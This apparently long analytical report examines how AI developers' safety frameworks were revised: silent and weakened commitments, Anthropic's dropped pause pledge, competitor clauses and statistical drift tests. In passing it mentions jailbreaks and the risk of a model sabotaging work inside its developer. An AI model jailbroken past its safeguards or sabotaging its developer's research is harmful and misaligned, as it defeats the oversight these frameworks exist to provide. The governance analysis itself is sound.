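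xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. The August version did not include this commitment. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and matched the old commitment with a new sentence saying that xAI "may also provide" red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. On that reading, xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing with the option of sharing documents.

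Zhu disagrees about the match. The codebook treats the offer of documents as a separate disclosure commitment and matches the old testing promise to a different sentence. It still codes the promise as weakened, on the dimension that covers who does the work. The disagreement changes the number of commitments counted, but both studies conclude that xAI loosened its promise of outside testing.

xAI published no account of this revision, so nobody can say what share of it the company disclosed. Zhu includes xAI's changes when counting weakenings and leaves them out of the silent revision rate. This means that a company can keep out of the headline figure by explaining nothing.

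Stelling and colleagues found more changes of this type in xAI's text. For example, xAI promised in the February draft to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the August version it says only that it "may notify" them.

### How much the companies left out

Across the twelve pairs of versions, Zhu coded 710 commitments. The table counts removed and relocated commitments as weakened.

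| Revision | Form of account | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
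| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 Feb 2025 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, Feb to Aug 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, Aug to Dec 2025 | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, Dec 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

The eight revisions with an account made 392 material changes. On the strict reading, 252 of them were silent (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). On the lenient reading, 118 were silent (30%). The difference, about a third of all material changes, consists of partial announcements like Microsoft's.

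The rates of undisclosed change depend on whether changes are counted by commitment or by section. If a company rewrites a section containing six commitments and describes the rewrite in one vague sentence, counting by commitment gives six undisclosed changes. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, treating a section as announced if the company's account properly announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher, commitment-level rates are more useful to someone who depends on a particular commitment, and the section-level rates to someone deciding which parts of a document to reread.

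Readers did not reliably learn more from longer accounts. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, which dropped the company's pause commitment, was more than 14,000 words long and had a strict rate of 67%. DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had a better rate, 48%. Lists had a slightly lower strict rate than prose, 61% against 70%, but with only eight revisions, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

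Zhu gives more weight to the number of separate items in an account. Revisions whose accounts had more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. Eight revisions are too few to make a correlation of that size convincing, and it shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. The redlined revision is better evidence for detailed accounts, but it is a single case.

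Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material modifications to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. The sample is too small to show that the law had no effect, and some of the later revisions may have had little to do with California, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

### Which way the commitments moved

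Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 out of 306) weakened them. The rows in the table add up to 307 changes, one more than the study's total, but the percentage is the same.

The 75% figure covers only the older commitments that materially changed. Of all the commitments in the older versions, roughly 43% became weaker or disappeared, 14% became stronger, and 43% did not materially change. The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments, which matter a great deal to any claim about an overall trend.

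Three revisions went against the pattern. In DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, only 38% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Meta's figure was 46%, and Meta also added 57 commitments, far more than anyone else. The third exception was xAI's revision of December 2025, but its figure is based on only four changes.

Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings, partly because it started with the longest lists of commitments and so had more to weaken. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings falls to 67%, while leaving out any other single company keeps it between 73% and 78%. If Zhu drops all 54 mixed changes, the share is 70%.

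Developers often removed numbers from their thresholds. Besides DeepMind's "2x", Anthropic dropped a rule requiring full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better training methods. Naver dropped a rule for re-evaluating models after a sixfold increase in performance. Until 2026, xAI's framework required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie, but the June 2026 version refers to acceptable risk in general terms.

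An outsider can check whether a model scored below 50%, but it is much harder to check whether a company's judgement of "acceptable" was right. However, a precise number can be wrong, and a company that learns this has a reason to remove it.

### Were weakenings harder to see?

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions with an account. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, where the reverse was true.

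DeepMind's version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate of all, and it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. On the strict reading, all six weakenings were silent, compared with only two of the ten strengthenings.

The 70% and 52% need careful handling, because they combine two different failings. Separating them gives the following picture, calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Direction of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
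|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Companies left weakenings out entirely about as often as strengthenings, and the difference in the last column could well be chance (p = 0.74 in Zhu's test). The imbalance comes from how companies described the changes they did mention. They usually said when a commitment had become stronger, but when one had become weaker, they were more likely to say only that something in that area had changed.

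This makes the finding narrower than the headline suggests. Companies were vaguer about bad news, but the study does not show that they omitted it more often, so it is weaker evidence against the idea that omissions are a by-product of specialisation. Vagueness is harder to explain that way, because someone who writes that a cadence is "adjusting" presumably knows whether it became more or less frequent.

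The strict comparison is also statistically uncertain. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 from a test that treats every change as independent. Changes within one revision share an author, a purpose and an account, so the real uncertainty is larger. In several revisions, the comparison also depends on only two to four strengthenings. Counting whole revisions avoids the first problem. If each revision were equally likely to lean either way, at least seven out of eight would lean towards silent weakenings about 3.5% of the time. This result is suggestive, but it would have been unremarkable with one more exception.

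These figures do not show why a company left a change out of its account, because a change counts as silent whether the company hid it, forgot it or thought it too small to mention.

### Files replaced under the same version label

All of these comparisons depend on each version number referring to only one text. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label.

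Most of the replacements were trivial. DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, OpenAI fixed some punctuation, and Microsoft repaired broken characters. xAI removed "AISI" from a list of organisations that had helped it identify topics for its biological weapons filter, a change Zhu judged not material.

Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025. By late March, it had replaced the file with one that had the same version number but contained two material changes. One narrowed the scope of the whole framework. The original covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement dropped the words "match or". The other changed the trigger for not releasing a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

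Both of Meta's texts are labelled "version 1.1", so a researcher who cites that version could mean either one, and two people could quote it accurately but disagree about what Meta had promised. One file in nine is weak evidence of a general problem, but a reader who relied on version numbers would have missed Meta's changes. Anyone who needs a baseline should therefore save the file itself and record its hash.

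### How far to trust the study

Zhu's study is a single-author preprint. Zhu designed the codebook and made the final decisions, and no other human coded the changes independently. The other coders were all language models from Anthropic's Claude family, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then decided the codes for 244 of them individually, and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Three fresh runs of the model later recoded all of them. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments where any run disagreed with the existing code, had new instances of the model code them blind, and settled the differences.

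These checks lowered one of the main results, the lenient rate, from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%. Zhu deserves credit for reporting both sets of figures, particularly as the revision made the companies look better. But the lenient rate is not yet a firm measurement, since rereading the evidence changed it by 23 points.

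Zhu measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu almost perfectly about which changes were material (0.94 and 1.00) and about what had happened to each commitment (0.92). They agreed much less about whether the company had announced the change (0.59 and 0.60), falling below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

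Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, and they did not overturn the overall findings. On the same sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The share of weakenings was 78% and 77%, compared with 85% under Zhu's.

High agreement between related models is also weaker evidence than high agreement between people, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes and all of these models followed instructions that Zhu wrote.

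The models show no obvious sign of having favoured Anthropic. The company's two traced revisions have more weakenings than any other company's, and their combined strict rate is about 62%, close to the average. These figures cannot rule out a subtler bias. Two people with no stake in the result could test for one by coding the fifty-commitment sample, which Zhu has released along with the texts, codes and scripts.

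Naver's first framework survives only as an English summary page, so some commitments counted as additions may be old ones that the summary left out. Nobody has applied the same method to other company documents, such as airline safety manuals or banks' terms, so it is also unclear whether 64% is unusually high or normal for documents that companies write about themselves.

It is fairly safe to conclude that most changes to existing commitments in these revisions weakened them, and that companies' own accounts of the changes are a poor substitute for reading both texts. The exact size of the silent share is less certain, and the lenient figure is the least certain.

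### Other ways to keep watch

Stelling and colleagues compared versions by scoring them against 65 criteria. xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment, so the researchers could record how each edit affected the scores. For instance, DeepMind's score for advisory and challenge functions fell when it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Unlike a count of commitments, this method shows whether a change matters to the quality of a framework. But it misses changes that fall outside the criteria, and the researchers caution that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practices.

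The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It also records alleged violations, which comparing texts would not reveal. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI published a framework in August 2025 with a limit of 50% on the MASK test of dishonesty, then one week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. According to Zhu's tracing, xAI had removed the 50% figure from its framework by the end of June 2026, though the order of events does not prove that the release led to the removal.

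Watchtower has no defined measure, and the Midas Project does not report how consistently different people would classify the same edit. Watchtower can show that a particular change happened, but not what proportion of changes companies leave out or whether more changes weaken the rules than strengthen them. Gallagher concludes that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model, but she bases this on a handful of cases from four companies.

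Automated collection can help track files that get replaced. Open Terms Archive has followed the policies of generative AI services since November 2025. It checks 56 documents from twelve services twice a day, so it could catch an edit within hours instead of depending on whatever copy the Internet Archive saved. Its collection focuses on how companies regulate the use of their products. Someone would still have to decide which edits were material.

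In 2021, Amos and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow more than a million privacy policies over time. Zhu calls their work the closest precedent for the study's method, which adds a comparison between the changes and each company's own account of them. That comparison requires close reading, which is one reason the study covers only twelve revisions.

Others can try the method on OpenAI's next revision. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after determining that its upcoming system Astra may have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. "Expect to" is a second-rung commitment on Zhu's scale, and a coder can look for the wording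 that replaces it in the new text and for any mention of it in the new changelog.

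## When is a loosened rule a justified revision?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It announced the rewrite and published its reasons, and the person who led the work answered critics in public. The removal is therefore the best-documented case of a company arguing that it improved a commitment by weakening it.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

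Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to contain the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

The promise set capability thresholds, each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft by criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. It never defined ASL-4 in detail, but the level would have included protection against theft by states. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed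 it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above the acceptable level | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A published explanation of why Anthropic is going ahead, with a duty to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
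| Protection against theft by states | Required for the most dangerous capabilities | Recommended to the industry |
| Model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | Threshold removed |
| ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels | A public "roadmap" of specific goals, which are not hard commitments |

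Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects part of the board, must approve the report.

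Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its promises about security audits there from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that its account of the policy's version 3.0 did not mention the connection. The move may have made those promises firmer, because California can now enforce them. But Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the older policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On that reading, the pause commitment was never in the text the state could enforce.

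### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that a company that pauses alone removes only its own share of the risk, because the danger to society depends on every developer of advanced AI. If careful developers paused while others continued, Anthropic argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

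A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments or rivals to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explains why he doubts this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in his own name. The early designers of such policies imagined a fairly clear line at which a model became dangerous. In practice, there is a wide grey zone where a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either.

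Karnofsky uses biological weapons as an example. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky expects that if a company stopped work because of evidence like this, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

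Karnofsky also argues that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as drastically. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it. Under version 3.0, staff can report that a risk is high without forcing the company to stop development.

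Some of the old targets also worked better as goals than others. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models resistant to jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. That was hard but possible, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many teams to cooperate on it. ASL-4 was so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline would not arrive. He compares this to running five kilometres, where a runner who aims for a personal record will finish faster than one who aims for the world record.

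Critics asked why Anthropic did not keep the promise until it had to choose. Karnofsky replied that a change at the last moment would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He does not rule out a future unilateral pause, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions in advance. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

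### What the critics say

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, agrees that competition puts pressure on voluntary promises but argues that if the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, the remedy is a standard that binds every developer. Gallagher also cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive models would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so even a company founded out of concern for safety would have to behave much like any other.

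The prediction came true, but that does not show whether the reasoning behind it was right. Karnofsky would agree that the old rule had become inconvenient, but he would add that it was also hindering safety work. Hermle and Leicht's argument does not address that claim.

Other critics felt misled. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs that forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had urged him to hold it to its thresholds. He said he had also warned them that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that they had dismissed the warning. According to Habryka, some people outside Anthropic then made plans assuming the company would succeed.

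Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka quoted, replied that he had only been describing the policy at the time, which did specify clearly when Anthropic would pause, and had not claimed that the text would never change. He added that the approach had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Habryka answered by analogy that a website that promises never to share private messages cannot excuse sharing them by pointing to a clause that lets it rewrite its privacy policy.

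Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. He wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression it was a binding promise, and that the company was responsible for that.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, were at first negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest text to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the loosening but not the reports and roadmaps. They also point out that a company that believes in the collective action argument should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic appears to be.

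Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement also supports another remedy, which is to have an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The pressure arises because the company that a pause would hurt makes that decision itself. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many candidates have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them. Version 3.0 therefore requires outside review only when a model is extremely capable and the published report leaves out important information. Version 3.2, from April 2026, goes a little further by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review and giving it the power to approve the reviewers.

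### Clauses that depend on competitors

A competitor clause lets a developer loosen its own rules because of what its rivals do. Anthropic has had one since 2023 and later widened it. Under version 1.0, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but it would also have to make a serious case for government action. Anthropic did not include this wider exception in its changelog for version 2.0.

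Version 3.0 instead starts from a lower level of protection and promises more in particular situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. These clauses can only raise Anthropic's duties, but they depend on evidence that the company expects to lack in many cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the appendix that contains them.

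OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

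Google DeepMind's provision is looser than OpenAI's. In version 2.0 of its framework, DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said it may adopt them only if others adopt similar ones. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Strict rules at DeepMind protect society much less if a comparable model is available elsewhere without safeguards. The provision has none of OpenAI's conditions, so one careless newcomer with a comparable model could give DeepMind a reason to relax its safeguards.

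OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but two companies could follow them sincerely and still lower each other's standards. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards worth 10 points, and each may cut its safeguards if they stay one point above the other's. Neither can inspect the other's safeguards, and each underestimates them by two points.

| Step | What happens | A's safeguards | B's safeguards |
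|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both companies are equally careful | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | A estimates that B is at 8, and cuts to 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | B estimates that A is at 7, and cuts to 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | A estimates that B is at 6, and cuts to 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | B estimates that A is at 5, and cuts to 6 | 7 | 6 |

If the estimates had been accurate, neither company could have made a cut. The conditions on rigorous confirmation and shared information therefore matter most, and they may be the hardest to meet. Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are.

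The condition on overall risk would also stop the slide if the companies measured each cut against the original 10 points for both companies. If A looks only at its next cut, after B has already made its own, the added risk may well seem small.

### Five tests for a loosened rule

Someone who wants to know whether a company has corrected a rule or eroded it can ask five questions.

- **Did the company cite new evidence?** A correction usually rests on something that the authors did not know when they wrote the rule.
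- **Did it announce the change and give reasons?** Critics can only test an argument that they have seen.
- **Did an equivalent safeguard replace the old one?** The replacement should reduce the same danger about as reliably.
- **Did the change come just before a release that the old rule would have blocked?** If so, the company had a strong motive to find the rule mistaken.
- **Would the authors have accepted the change when they wrote the rule?** This brings the comparison back to the rule's original purpose.

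The answers are evidence for or against a change, but none is decisive. A company can announce a bad change with a full explanation, or make a good one at a suspicious moment.

### Applying the tests to version 3.0

Anthropic had new evidence, from experience, that tests often give ambiguous results near a threshold, but its evidence that its security targets were out of reach was older. It cited a 2024 RAND report to show how hard it would be to keep out the most capable states. The report described the highest level of security as "currently not possible", but in May 2025 Anthropic still described its required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning. The level RAND described was also higher than the one that roughly corresponded to ASL-4.

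Anthropic announced the rewrite and explained its thinking at length, but did not use the word "pause" in the announcement. Karnofsky was more direct, saying that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied commitments to pause. Anthropic published no redline, and by Zhu's strict count it made about two-thirds of the material changes silently. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, the only entry on that list was the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks.

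Nothing in version 3.0 does the same job as the pause commitment. A Risk Report can inform the public that a model is dangerous, but it does not keep the model off the market. Regular reports are an improvement if Anthropic would have broken its promise to pause anyway, but they are a poor substitute if there was a fair chance that it would have kept that promise.

The timing is less suspicious than it first appears. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, though it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. The thresholds that could have forced a long pause were further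 away. Still, when the company's leaders changed the rule, they knew they might reach those thresholds fairly soon.

Later events could provide a clearer answer. According to Williams and Freund, the new threshold for automated AI research uses the definition that Anthropic had already adopted for its highest research threshold: a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached this threshold while the company's security was still too weak to stop states, the old rule would have required it to hold the model back, unless it used its competitor clause.

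It is doubtful that Anthropic would have accepted version 3.0 in 2023. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the general idea that year, does say he never saw a unilateral pause as a core goal. METR's introductory post even suggested an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, provided they told their staff, board and government that their own work was no longer safe. But Anthropic chose a much narrower exception for its first version. It had evidently considered reckless rivals and decided that ordinary competition was not a sufficient excuse.

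Based on these answers, Anthropic had a reasonable case for redesigning the thresholds. It had a weaker case for replacing them with so little restraint, because that case rests mainly on the claim that Anthropic would not, or should not, have paused alone.

### Applying the tests to the May 2025 security change

A much smaller revision does worse on some of the tests. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which kinds of thieves Anthropic must guard against. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees acting for a government. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

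Whether the old text would have blocked that release depends on how one reads it. According to Karnofsky, some people believed that ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, a requirement he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had assumed a less demanding standard. Even on the strict reading, Anthropic could perhaps have gone ahead, because its policy allowed temporary measures when it could not meet the ASL-3 requirements immediately.

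Anthropic was open about the change, publishing a redline and explaining its reasons, although it called the revision minor. It argued, without citing new evidence, that these thefts mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For biological weapons, the concern was that many people might use an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. For automated AI research, the concern was sabotage by the model itself inside the company.

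The argument about biological weapons does not cover the case where a single employee steals a model and puts it online, which would give everyone unguarded access. It is stronger if the employee is working for a state, since a government would have reason to keep a stolen model to itself.

Anthropic named no replacement safeguard because it argued that none was necessary. The earlier authors had considered disloyal employees and excluded only the hardest case, which suggests that they meant the standard to cover the others. The timing, the lack of new evidence and the narrower protection point towards limited erosion. The best counterargument is that a company may discover what a standard demands only when it has to meet it. Honest corrections would then also tend to come shortly before a release, so timing alone cannot distinguish them from convenient ones.

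### Where the tests give no verdict

Some of the tests depend on facts that outsiders cannot obtain. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close it was to meeting the stricter reading of ASL-3 in May 2025, and perhaps nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise to pause. The dispute over version 3.0 also depends on a forecast of how governments and rivals would react if a leading company paused. Karnofsky expects they would mostly carry on, while Williams and Freund think a pause could have prompted action. No comparable case shows who is right.

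The question about the original authors is hard to answer when they disagree about what they wrote. Habryka's account suggests that many employees saw the policy as a firm promise, while Karnofsky always thought of it as a first draft. Both views may have been common inside Anthropic from the start.

The tests also apply to one revision at a time. In 2024, a reviewer could have called Anthropic's wider competitor clause a realistic adjustment to the earlier emergency clause. In 2026, a reviewer could point out, as Williams and Freund did, that the pause commitment had already been conditional, so dropping it changed less than it seemed. Both judgements are defensible, but together the two revisions replaced a promise that Anthropic could suspend only in an extreme emergency with one that applies mainly when its rivals are far behind or equally careful.

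## When do separate changes amount to a trend?

Two small revisions in the same direction could easily be a coincidence, but twenty probably could not. Most AI rules fall between these two cases, so anyone who claims that a rule is drifting needs a way to add up the changes and judge whether chance could have produced the total.

### A running total with an alarm

Factories faced this problem long before AI companies did. A machine can slip slightly out of adjustment and make parts that each pass inspection, even though their average size is wrong. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting such shifts, the cumulative sum test (CUSUM). The inspector keeps a running total of small deviations and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit.

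To use the test on a safety framework, a reviewer gives each revision a score, x, which is positive if the revision loosened the framework and negative if it tightened it. The running total after revision t is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The total, S(t), starts at zero. The reviewer subtracts an allowance, k, from every score so that trivial edits do not build up. The "max" in the formula stops the total from falling below zero. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, h.

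Suppose a reviewer would object to any single revision that scores 1 or more. The reviewer sets k at 0.2 and h at 1.5, and a company then makes five revisions.

| Revision | Score | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 | 1.8 (alarm) |

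No single score reaches 1, so a reviewer who judged each revision separately would never object. The running total passes 1.5 at the fifth revision.

A lower limit would have caught the loosening sooner, but it would also produce more false alarms. Two more invented companies illustrate the size of both effects. Company A loosens its framework by one point in every revision. Company B tosses a coin at each revision to decide whether to loosen or tighten by one point, so it has no trend. The allowance is still 0.2.

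| Limit (h) | Alarm for company A | Chance of a false alarm for company B within five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2nd revision | 59% |
| 2.2 | 3rd revision | 25% |
| 3 | 4th revision | 9% |

Raising k also reduces false alarms, but it makes gradual loosening easier to miss. With an allowance of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the total in the five-revision example would reach only 0.8, too low to trigger the alarm. A company that loosens its framework by no more than k at each revision never triggers it, so at k = 0.2, ten revisions could remove two full points undetected. The test therefore cannot replace an occasional direct comparison between the latest version and the baseline.

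Factory engineers often set k at half the size of the shift they want to catch, and choose h by studying how much the machine varies when it is working well. Nobody has a comparable record of normal revisions to AI safety frameworks, so a monitor would have to choose both numbers by judgement, and should publish them before reading the next revision.

The floor at zero matters when a company has previously strengthened its rules. Suppose the company in the first example had begun by tightening its framework by 3 points. Without the floor, the total would have dropped to −3.2, and the five loosenings would have brought it back only to −1.4. With the floor, the alarm sounds just as before, even though the framework is still slightly stronger than the original because the company added 3 points and removed 2.8. An alarm therefore indicates a run of loosening, and a monitor should also report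 the overall change since the baseline. Running the same formula with the signs reversed would detect a run of strengthening.

### How many revisions are enough?

Suppose a reviewer ranks the four published versions of a company's framework by strength. There are 24 possible orders, and only one runs steadily from strongest to weakest. If strength were unrelated to date, the probability of getting that order by chance would be 1 in 24, or about 0.04. This is the strongest result four versions can give, and it only just meets the usual standard of 0.05. If one neighbouring pair is out of order, the probability of a decline at least that steady rises to 4 in 24, or about 0.17.

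Even 1 in 24 overstates the evidence. The calculation assumes that every ranking of the four versions was equally likely, but companies write each new version by editing the last one. If each of the three edits was as likely to tighten the framework as to loosen it, all three would loosen it one time in eight.

Few companies have enough versions for this kind of test. In Zhu's collection, Anthropic has nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have two each, and a single revision can't show a trend. The alternative is to pool the companies and test whether revisions across the industry mostly go in the same direction.

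Whether separate changes amount to a trend depends heavily on what one counts. The table shows the results of a sign test on Zhu's figures, excluding newly added commitments for now. The last column gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if weakening and strengthening were equally likely.

| What is counted | Leaning towards weakening | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|
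| Single changes | 230 of 306 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Revisions | 9 of 12 | 0.073 |
| Revisions, without one that contains a single change | 8 of 11 | 0.113 |
| Revisions, with Anthropic's move from 3.0 to 3.1 added | 10 of 13 | 0.046 |
| Companies | 6 of 7 | 0.063 |

The 306 changes come in clusters, but the first row counts each one as a separate piece of evidence, which is why its result looks overwhelming. For example, Anthropic altered many commitments at once when it decided to separate its own promises from its recommendations to the industry. If all the changes in a revision always moved together, the 306 changes would contain no more information than twelve revisions.

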